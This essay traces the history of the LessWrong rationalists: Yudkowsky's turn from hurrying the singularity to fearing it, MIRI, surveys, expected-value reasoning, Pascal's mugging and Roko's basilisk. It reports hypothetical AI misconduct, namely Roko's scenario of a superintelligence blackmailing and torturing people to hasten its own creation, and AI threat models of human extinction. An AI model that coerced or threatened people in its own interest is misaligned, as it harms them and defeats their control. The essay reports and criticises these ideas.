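# The LessWrong rationalists and the singularity: how the belief took hold, who rejected it and why

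## From transhumanist mailing lists to LessWrong

LessWrong is a web forum about how to reason well and what artificial intelligence will do to humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded it in February 2009. The people who gathered around it and a few related blogs call themselves rationalists, a name unrelated to the seventeenth-century philosophers. They wanted to correct habitual mistakes in human thinking. Many also came to expect that machines would surpass humans at nearly every kind of thinking, and that this might kill everyone.

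The older word for that turning point is the singularity, the predicted time when technology, usually machine intelligence, changes the world beyond what people can foresee or control. Over the years donors, colleagues and members have turned away from the movement for different reasons. Some reject the forecast, while others object to the reasoning behind it, the organisations, or the social life that grew up around them. It is easier to tell these people apart knowing that the belief in the singularity came before the forum and the lessons in reasoning. Yudkowsky was writing about the singularity ten years before he began the essays that made his name, and for several of those years he wanted it to arrive as fast as possible.

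### Three meanings of one word

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth.

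Other people used "singularity" to mean other things, and Yudkowsky tried to separate the meanings in a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). He described a modest claim and a strong claim for each school.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the accelerating change school. It holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so the future will change faster than people expect from the pace they have lived through. In the strong version, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves that let a forecaster say with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil projects forward trends in areas such as computer chips, internet speed, gene sequencing and brain scanning, and the reference page on LessWrong gives his date for the singularity as 2045.

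Yudkowsky called Vinge's own idea the event horizon. It holds that every advance so far came out of human brains, so once something smarter does the inventing, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong version holds that nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds appear, just as nobody could know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing as well as Deep Blue.

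The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises his 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find still more improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky placed himself in this school. In his strong version of the idea, the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size.

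The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. This contradicts the event horizon claim, because he is trying to outguess a mind greater than his own, and the intelligence explosion claim, because such minds would make progress much faster than the old curve. Yudkowsky complained of people who mashed the three ideas into "Singularity paste". He also complained of a fourth meaning, that some crazy nerds expect some unspecified huge thing to happen, and said people had reinvented it after reading only a blog post about a newspaper article on the subject.

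In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan admitted that his 2008 video interview with Yudkowsky had gone badly because he had wrongly assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. The distinction between Kurzweil's argument and Good's suits Yudkowsky, since it frees him from defending Kurzweil's curves and dates, but it is still fair. Showing that technological progress follows no smooth exponential would damage Kurzweil's case and leave Good's largely unaffected.

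A different kind of doubt also appeared early, on *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a page hosted by the economist Robin Hanson. One contributor pointed out that any singularity in an equation disappears once you add "a simple resistive term". He also said that nothing works perfectly, and that a small group racing ahead would run into glitches, power failures and the anger of everyone left behind.

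### From hurrying the singularity to fearing it

Yudkowsky began in Vinge's school. At seventeen he was posting to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the list about a web page he had just written, "Staring into the Singularity", which was meant to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The page offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

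Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) described in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* how he had got there. He had grown up on science fiction and a popular book about transhumanists, and he wanted to explore the galaxy, build his own planet and live more or less for ever. Then he borrowed a book of Vinge's from the library and read that history would reach a point past which extrapolation breaks down. His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his next was, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

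By this time he also had an argument, which he laid out and took to pieces ten years later on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs it roughly as follows. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, namely zero. Now take an action's expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With p as the probability that life has meaning, that comes to

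p × (the action's value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is the same whatever anyone does, so it doesn't affect any comparison between actions, and people should therefore, the argument went, act as though life has meaning even without knowing what it is. Philosophers have failed to find that meaning for 2,500 years, but a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, could find it, so humanity should build one. The same reasoning applied to the objection that the machine might exterminate us. Either extermination is the right thing to do, or nothing is right and there are no grounds for objecting.

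Yudkowsky later found many faults in this argument. One was that the zero is arbitrary, since a hundred would cancel just as well. The worst was an assumption he had never written down, that if pure logic could compel any mind to do something, that action must be what people mean by "right".

This explains an odd feature of the 1998 message. In it he already grants that superhuman minds might take people apart for spare atoms, merely for efficiency, and says he is willing to accept a painful death for himself, those he loves and the entire human race. He adds that his dedication to the singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of these things moved anywhere between 0% and 90%. So he had thought of extinction quite early on but did not count it as a reason to stop.

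He was also in a hurry because he thought that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would soon give armies weapons able to sterilise the planet. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces an early passage in which he gives humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it" and expects a nanotechnological war before 2015, compared with 2020 for a self-improving AI. He says this is why he is not being picky about what kind of singularity he will accept.

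*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) turned this into a project to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. Volunteers would write the core of the system as open-source software, and businesses would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, so that a whole industry would improve it. He wanted a nonprofit to pay for the early work, rich supporters in Silicon Valley, and no interference from politicians. He proposed to evade any regulation of AI that his side failed to prevent.

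Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, and Brian Atkins was its first funder. At the time Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would discover morality by itself, so he had never needed to think about the details. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls his first doubt, the thought that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He had an easy reply: if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences is not right either. But people who felt that way would have a motive to back a rival project. Atkins, too, would presumably rather live, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for something he would object to. So he started to work out a fallback morality that a programmer could write into the machine.

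Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was a long analysis of how to design an AI with benevolent goals. "Friendly AI" was the early name for what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky was still in a hurry, though, and thought he was nearly ready to write the program.

Yudkowsky dates the break with his earlier views to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that he saw then what his 1997 proposals would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had always known that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but he had assumed that if people survived long enough to start an intelligence explosion, the resulting AI would be too smart to go wrong. Now he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments for pressing on. He stopped telling people that delaying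 for safety would only let careless rivals win. The hardest part was telling other AI researchers that he was not ready to write code, because the admission lowered his standing in the field. He writes that his "training as a rationalist" began then.

These accounts may not be fully reliable, because Yudkowsky wrote them around 2008 to teach a lesson, and in one of them he warns that memory is reconstructed and asks readers not to make him look at his old writings. But the old messages are still online, and they confirm the main line of the story. In 1998 he could ask whether it would be "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". A few years later he no longer believed that whatever a superintelligence did would be right, so he saw the death of humanity as simply a disaster. LessWrong's index page to the essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, dates the final change in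 his thinking to 2003.

Yudkowsky still intended to build a friendly AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, his institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and the wording changed only in 2007. Its staff later described the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yet as late as 2013, according to the notes of a discussion with the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem of friendly AI and that his institute's mission was therefore to "just go do it". He now thinks nobody should build a superintelligence yet, though he still wants the transhumanist future he wanted as a boy. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*,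 on the website for the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, he says he "spent several years as an accelerationist" before he saw that alignment does not happen automatically.

### The institute and the blogs

By then, believers had moved their discussion to a new mailing list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". It carried its first message in February 2000 and dealt with transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. The institute published technical plans and started work on Flare, a programming language meant for building the AI. It became better known under Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004 to 2009, and from 2006 to 2012 it held an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. The philosopher David Chalmers, who was not part of the movement, spoke at one of the Summits. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute, called the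 Summit valuable in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), but said the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of friendly AI.

In November 2006 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on the ways human judgement goes wrong. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists 21 contributors from one of the blog's earliest versions, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several economists. Most of the 21 had no stake in the singularity. Yudkowsky soon became one of the two main writers. The essays he posted there up to 2009, later known as the Sequences, became the movement's founding texts. He has said that readers may see them as the letter he wished he could have written to his younger self.

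Late in 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for weeks on Overcoming Bias over whether an intelligence explosion was likely. Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). A few weeks after the argument, Yudkowsky left the blog for a new site, LessWrong. A trial version, seeded with his old posts, went live at the end of February 2009, and ordinary users could post from 5 March. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

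When the new site opened, its founder, Yudkowsky, banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) until the end of April. He thought that Overcoming Bias had lately carried too much about the singularity and too little about rationality. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, users took to calling the banned subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and the institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The posts from that April archived on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong, cover topics such as why bystanders fail to help and whether an eccentric diet works, and the diet discussion drew 232 comments.

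Yudkowsky's interest in AI almost certainly came before his interest in teaching reasoning, though the rule must have given newcomers in March 2009 the opposite impression. He had worked on AI for more than a decade, and by his own account he took up the study of reasoning because his reasoning about AI had nearly led him to do something terrible. He also had the institute to support. James Miller, an economist who gave it money, later wrote that one purpose of LessWrong was to persuade people to give to charity rationally, in the hope that some of the donations would go to Yudkowsky's organisation. The rule lasted about two months. It shows that he wanted people to learn to think before they argued about the singularity, and perhaps also that he knew the subject could take over a website.

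Yudkowsky still seems to have been sincere about teaching people to reason. He and his colleagues put real work into it, and in time they set up a separate organisation for it, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops. But CFAR developed alongside the institute, which announced CFAR's name in its own progress report in May 2012. In the 2013 conversation Yudkowsky said that he wanted to hand "community growth stuff" to CFAR as far as possible, so that the institute could get on with research.

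That year the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky had come to dislike the word "singularity". He wrote that its meaning had been much narrower when he started, that it had since picked up unsavoury associations, and that the sort of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law.

### Harry Potter, decline and relaunch

The movement's most successful recruiting tool was Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a retelling for adults in which Harry is brought up on science and investigates magic by experiment. Yudkowsky published it online in instalments from 28 February 2010 to March 2015 and pointed readers to LessWrong along the way. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through the story. When MIRI asked nearly everyone who had donated more than $3,000 in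 2013 how they first came across the institute, four named the story.

After that the forum declined. In February 2013 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of its most popular writers, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and much of the audience followed him there. On LessWrong, a user downvoted other people's old comments in bulk. Moderators banned him in July 2014, but by December he seemed to be back under another name. In December 2016 the moderators switched off downvoting.

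That year Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, and a user called Vaniver began an effort to revive the site. Oliver Habryka announced "LessWrong 2.0" in June 2017, and an open trial followed in September. The full relaunch came in 2018, together with the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical alignment work. This time there was no ban on discussing AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, now runs both sites and Lighthaven, a conference campus in a former inn nearby.

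### Who the members are

Most information about LessWrong's members comes from surveys on the site. Of the 558 users who answered the 2023 survey, 75% were cisgender men, 10% were women, and the rest described themselves as transgender or non-binary. Most were between 25 and 35. Almost half lived in the United States, and most of the others lived in Western Europe or Canada. 79% were white and not Hispanic. Most had at least a bachelor's degree and worked in computing, engineering or another technical field. Two thirds were atheists. Their politics were more mixed than outsiders tend to expect, with 32% choosing liberal, 25% libertarian and 22% social democratic.

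If those 558 people were a random sample of users, a figure of 25% would be accurate to within about four points either way. But they were volunteers, and people who fill in a long form on a forum are likely to be the ones who care most about it. The survey misses casual readers, people who drifted away, and most of those who left in anger. The number of responses also varied, from 1,636 in 2013 to 3,060 in 2016 and 558 in 2023, which may have depended more on how heavily the survey was advertised than on the size of the forum. A change of a few points between years therefore means little. The Harry Potter figure has the same weakness, since it counts only readers who stayed long enough to take part.

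Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort, overlaps heavily with the rationalists. In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 664 of the 3,060 respondents (21.7%) called themselves effective altruists. Surveys of effective altruists, a different set of people, provide an outside check on the link between the two groups. In 2014, 31% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, and by 2020 the figure had fallen to 8.2%.

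## How the community reasons about uncertain futures

Rationalists and effective altruists share a method for making decisions when the future is uncertain, which Yudkowsky taught in the Sequences and in several tutorials. A person assigns a probability to a claim, revises it as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Statisticians and economists had long worked this way. Yudkowsky and his readers applied the method to events that have never happened, such as the arrival of a superintelligence, and most disputes about their reasoning begin with that application.

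### Updating on evidence

People use Bayes' rule to work out how far evidence should change a belief. Rationalists are fond of it, and Yudkowsky joked in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* about the "strange enthusiasm" the equation produces in its students.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) starts with a group of patients in which one is sick for every four who are healthy. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result is three times as likely from a sick patient as from a healthy one. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by three gives odds of 3 to 4 that a patient who tests positive is sick, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. LessWrong's *Bayes' rule* gives the same calculation.

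Now take a claim about the future. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that machines will outthink humans in her lifetime, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then a program does a job that experts had thought was decades away, and she judges this four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her new odds are 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. In one line:

(0.10 × 4) ÷ (0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.40 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.31

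Another equally strong piece of evidence would raise her odds to 16 to 9, or 64%, if it is independent of the first. Two newspaper reports about the same program are one piece of evidence, and a person who counts both ends up at 64% when she should still be at 31%. This mistake is easy to make in a community whose members read the same few blogs.

A doctor can get her numbers by counting patients, but nobody can count worlds in which people did or did not build a superintelligence, so the reader's 10% and ratio of four are both guesses. Yudkowsky thinks the rule is useful even without exact figures. In the Scientific American interview, he gave the example of Mormons, who expect to feel a burning in the heart if the Book of Mormon is true. He set the odds at a billion to one against the book and argued that the feeling cannot overcome such odds, because people who expect it may well have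 it even if the book is false. He added that many unusually accurate forecasters know Bayes' rule but rarely make up specific probabilities, according to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied them.

When used this loosely, the rule mostly helps a person separate evidence from other reasons for changing her mind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a good example in *Book Review* (2019). He had long thought worries about AI a distraction from climate change. Progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, persuaded him that human-level AI within our lifetimes was "an actual live possibility". He had also grown closer to the rationalists because they stood by him when strangers attacked him online, but he says this was no evidence about how likely a dangerous AI was. He was still undecided about whether AI would threaten civilisation even in the next 500 years.

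### Multiplying lives by probabilities

In *Feeling Moral*, one of the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks readers to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. Most people choose the certain option. The gamble has the higher expected value, 0.9 × 500 = 450 lives, and he calls the popular choice foolish. He then describes the same options in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. Most people given this description choose the gamble. The outcomes are the same in both versions, so some people's choices must depend on the wording.

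Yudkowsky's advice is to ignore the feeling and "shut up and multiply". Members adopted the phrase as a slogan, and LessWrong's *Shut up and multiply* defends it by arguing that known biases can make the result of a correct calculation look horrifying. Yudkowsky notes in a parenthesis that the calculation assumes each extra life saved is worth as much as the one before.

With that assumption, remote futures matter a great deal. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of human extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, and far more if people who have not been born yet count too. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, sets out several possible totals in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, and the first three rows below use his figures.

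| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8 billion | 8 |
| The next ten generations | 80 billion | 80 |
| Everyone who could ever be born, on one estimate | 625 quadrillion | 625 million |
| A figure common in arguments about extinction | 10^52 | 10^43 |

The last figure comes from a critic whom Scott Alexander quotes in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). The critic complains that the probabilities in such calculations are "literally just made up". If a $1,000 gift to MIRI lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, it saves 10^35 lives on average, but if it lowers the chance by 10^-65, it saves a ten-trillionth of a life.

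The critic is right that nobody can measure such a number, and a total that changes this much with a guess cannot guide a donation. But choosing the smaller guess is no more modest. A probability of 10^-65 is lower than the chance of winning a one-in-a-hundred-million lottery eight times in a row, so anybody who gives that figure is claiming to know a lot about AI.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky himself had found a worse problem with these sums. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if his existence is unlikely, since the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky described a version with finite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging* in October 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

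The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The mugger's number has one more arrow.

His story is almost certainly false, so a person following the method gives it a tiny probability. Yudkowsky used a standard way of setting priors, Solomonoff induction, in which each extra bit needed to write a hypothesis as a computer program halves its probability. But a very short program can produce 3↑↑↑↑3. The number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks, and a person who multiplies the two will hand over the money.

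Yudkowsky said he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay the mugger. A human can dismiss the mugger, but Yudkowsky was worried about an AI, which would do whatever its code implied. He admitted he had no satisfactory answer.

Some readers thought the possibilities would cancel out, since the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he gets his five dollars. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and that with so many lives at stake, even a slight difference keeps the possibilities from cancelling out.

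Others wanted to give a scenario a lower prior the more people it hurts. Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging* cites a comment in which Robin Hanson mentioned this idea two days after the post, and the essayist Gwern Branwen argues for a version of it in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. If a threat to a thousand times as many people is a thousand times less credible, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. It is hard to justify the penalty except by saying that it gives the answer we want. Yudkowsky had considered a similar penalty on scenarios that take a lot of computing, but he noticed that it would also count against the existence of galaxies, because lights on a painted backdrop would take less computing to simulate.

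One can also cap the value of any outcome. Suppose a world with *n* people living good lives is worth 1 − 1/*n*². Ten people for certain are then worth 0.99. A 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 people, with a 10% chance of nobody, is worth only 0.9, so under this formula the certain ten are better. Better formulas exist, but any cap conflicts with the premise of *Feeling Moral* that an extra life is always worth the same.

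The Effective Altruism Forum essay *On expected utility, part 2* argues against ignoring very small probabilities. Its author would rather toss a coin that saves five lives on heads than save one life for certain. Suppose the coin lands heads and the next choice is between saving five lives for certain and tossing again for 25. Someone who would accept ten such tosses in a row has chosen about a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 9.8 million lives over saving one life for certain, and it is hard to say at which toss the choice became unreasonable.

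Karnofsky's answer, which he first gave on GiveWell's blog in 2011, is to distrust the estimate. Suppose somebody calculates that one project has one chance in ten billion of saving 10^30 lives, while another has an even chance of saving one. The first project's expected value is then 2 × 10^20 times as high. Karnofsky would compare that figure with how much good projects usually do, and would suspect that the calculation was wrong, perhaps because saving one person also helps others in ways nobody counted. Of the answers, this seems to me the closest to how sensible people behave, though they still have to judge how much to discount the estimate.

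The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has said that any decision theory that avoids Pascal's mugging has some other very counterintuitive result.

Yudkowsky denies that the case for worrying about AI is a Pascal's mugging. He coined the term for what he saw as a fallacy, and he has written that people who work on extinction risks should not argue from small probabilities. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging*, people misuse the term when they apply it to anything with high stakes, whatever the probability. One donor's chance of changing the outcome may be tiny, as one voter's is, even when either outcome is quite possible. This defence works only if the probability of the catastrophe is not tiny, and the argument for expecting it has many steps.

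### Chains and alternative routes

Yudkowsky has warned his readers about long arguments. In the Scientific American interview he described a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would also break off diplomatic ties, and another group estimated the chance of the diplomatic break alone. The first group's estimate was higher, which cannot be right. Two events can never be more likely together than either is alone, so extra details make a story less probable even as they make it more convincing.

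Suppose a forecast depends on five steps, each 80% likely to be true if the previous ones are. The chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so a person who finds every step convincing should still think the conclusion is probably false.

An event that can happen in several ways is more likely than any one of them. If there are three independent routes, each with only a 10% chance, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^3, or 73%, leaving a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. So someone who finds each route unconvincing should still take the event seriously.

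Sceptics argue that the singularity requires a chain of events. Someone must build AGI, it must be able to improve itself, the improvements must continue up to superintelligence, its goals must clash with ours, and nobody must manage to stop it. Alexander Kruel, an early critic, called reasoning that depends on such a chain a castle in the air. Defenders reply that each step could happen in more than one way. For example, many groups are trying to build AGI by different methods, and only one has to succeed.

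Yudkowsky's remarks in the interview fit both descriptions. He named three conceivable worlds in which his institute's work would turn out to be unnecessary: one with no intelligence explosion, one where the methods for controlling weak AIs also work for strong ones, and one where any sufficiently advanced AI is bound to be nice. Disaster requires all three possibilities to be false. If each had an independent 20% chance of being true, the probability of needing the institute's work would be about 51%.

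He also had several arguments for one of the links, the claim that AI can improve far beyond the human level. For example, computer chess did not run into diminishing returns when it reached human strength, and human brains are not vastly larger than those of chimpanzees. These arguments strengthen that link but not the other two. He also thought it unlikely that the first superhuman intelligence would come from merging humans with machines or from copying the brain's algorithms, so he can't count those routes in favour of his conclusion, although another forecaster might.

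Both calculations also depend on how the parts are related. If AGI is easy to build, it may well be easy to improve. If the first of the five steps has an 80% chance, and each of the others has a 95% chance once the first has happened, the total is 65% rather than 33%. Dependence can also lower the total for several routes, because three routes that rely on the same mistaken assumption will fail together, and the total falls back towards 10%. I think the case for disaster is a chain of steps, some of which could happen in more than one way, and that the disagreement is mostly about these conditional probabilities, which nobody has been able to measure.

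### Inside views, outside views and analogies

The inside view is a prediction from a model of the particular case, and the outside view is a prediction from how similar cases turned out. A couple planning a new kitchen takes the inside view if they add up the time each job should take, and the outside view if they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. The outside view is often more accurate here, because the neighbours' times include delays that nobody plans for.

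Applied to AI, the outside view usually counts against the rationalists, because many past predictions of the end of the world have failed. Horgan put a version of this to Yudkowsky when he called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whatever the truth about computers, so their escapism is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to one in Bayes' rule. He said that the way to check a claim that there are goblins in the closet is to look in the closet.

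That is a good reply to a charge about motives, but a weaker one to the record of failed predictions, which is evidence about how often such arguments go wrong. Karnofsky gives this sort of evidence more weight than Yudkowsky does. He finds mostly speculative arguments unstable, and expects that further thought will usually bring them back towards the outside view.

But a forecaster has to choose which cases count as similar to the arrival of a superintelligence. Failed prophecies suggest that nothing will happen, and most past inventions suggest that people will be better off. To explain the rationalists' fear, Aaronson mentions what humans did to woolly mammoths and are now doing to gorillas. No rule settles which of these cases is most similar.

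Rationalists often argue from analogies when data are missing. To explain why he does not expect humans to merge with machines, Yudkowsky said that it took a century after the first cars before anyone could even begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and that a car would still be faster. The analogy makes his view clear but is not much evidence for it. The chess example is better evidence because programmers built the machines and could see how strong they became. Mark Friedenbach, a former member, objected to using thought experiments as evidence at all. They can still expose a conflict between a person's beliefs, as Pascal's mugging does, but they cannot show how a real machine will behave.

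### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted the thought experiment that outsiders now most often associate with the site. *Roko's basilisk*, an account of the episode that members later wrote for the site, is sympathetic to LessWrong but quotes the people involved at length.

Roko was building on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who follows causal decision theory considers only what her choice will cause, so she defects.

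But if the players are exact copies of each other, they will choose alike, so they can only end up with $10 each or $1 each, and it seems better to cooperate. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, proposed a theory that gives this answer by treating a decision as the result of a computation that may be running in more than one place. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, credits Douglas Hofstadter with a related idea, that sufficiently similar players should cooperate.

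Roko's argument went roughly as follows:

1. One day there may be a superintelligence that wants what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky had proposed this goal, under the name coherent extrapolated volition.
2. Such a machine would want to have come into existence as soon as possible, because of all the good it could do.
3. It would reason by something like timeless decision theory, so its decisions could be linked with those of people who lived before it.
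4. Some people today can imagine its reasoning well enough for a threat from it to influence them, especially people who have thought about this argument.
5. It might therefore commit itself to punishing everyone who knew about the risk of extinction and did not give all their disposable income to reduce it.

Roko concluded that nobody should build a machine with this goal. Popular versions usually say he was trying to frighten people into donating, the opposite of what he was arguing. When another user said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob.

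Most of the commenters rejected the argument. Under causal decision theory, its fifth step fails because, once the machine exists, torturing people for their past actions uses resources and changes nothing. According to LessWrong, causal decision theory is the most popular theory among working decision theorists, so most of them have no reason to consider the argument further.

People who prefer a decision theory like Yudkowsky's have to work harder to answer Roko's argument about a machine that threatens torture. One objection is that the threat only works if the victim knows in great detail how the machine reasons. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried. The machine would also do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. And a person can decide never to give in to blackmail, so a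 blackmailer has nothing to gain. Most people do not want anyone tortured, so a machine that did this would hardly be doing what humanity wants. Nobody has proved formally that these decision theories are safe from blackmail, but Roko's argument works only if every step holds.

Roko mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky was furious and called Roko an idiot. He told readers, largely in capitals, not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. He deleted the post and the discussion and banned the subject for about five years.

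Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct, but was afraid that some variant of it might work. That would make it an information hazard, an idea that does harm by spreading, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading it. His original comment partly supports this account, since he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try it would know enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an extra motive to do extremely evil things, so he seems to have taken the danger somewhat more seriously at the time than he later remembered.

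Yudkowsky's reason for deleting the post about Roko's basilisk is odd given his response to Pascal's mugging. He wrote that since the idea had no upside, "its probability of being true was irrelevant". Three years earlier, he had refused to let a tiny chance of an enormous harm decide whether he should hand over five dollars. He let one decide this time because he thought deleting a post would do no harm, but the ban drew attention to the argument and kept members from explaining on their own site that they rejected it. For several years the main source on the subject was RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong. In 2014 Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and said that at least some members believed everything it required.

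In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 1,469 people answered a question about whether Roko's argument, known as Roko's basilisk, was correct. Of these, 72% said no, and 23% thought it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. Only 75 people, or 5%, gave a plain yes, and eight of those had said they did not know what the argument was. About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, but only 93 people, about 6%, had ever worried about it for a day or more.

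The survey is also relevant to the suspicion that MIRI made money from the fear. Believers were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, but their gifts came to $6,601, about 5% of the total and roughly their share of respondents. These figures would leave out people the idea had driven away. Yudkowsky's 2014 claim that "nobody has actually been bitten by it" also looks weaker now, since Ziz LaSota, the central figure of the Zizians, wrote of coming to fear endless torture by hostile AIs.

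The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* also includes comments from some respondents. One called the basilisk "silly and mildly off-putting" but found the Sequences too useful to throw away. Another complained that people inside and outside LessWrong had focused so much on how ridiculous the basilisk was that they never considered more plausible ideas of the same kind.

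## The intelligence explosion argument and its critics

The argument that AI will lead to disaster has several steps, and most of the serious criticism is aimed at the claim that an AI able to improve itself would keep improving until it far surpassed humans. Critics of this step can accept that machines will one day match humans at intellectual work, but they doubt that the growth after that would be fast or would last.

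### Good's argument

I. J. Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
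4. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

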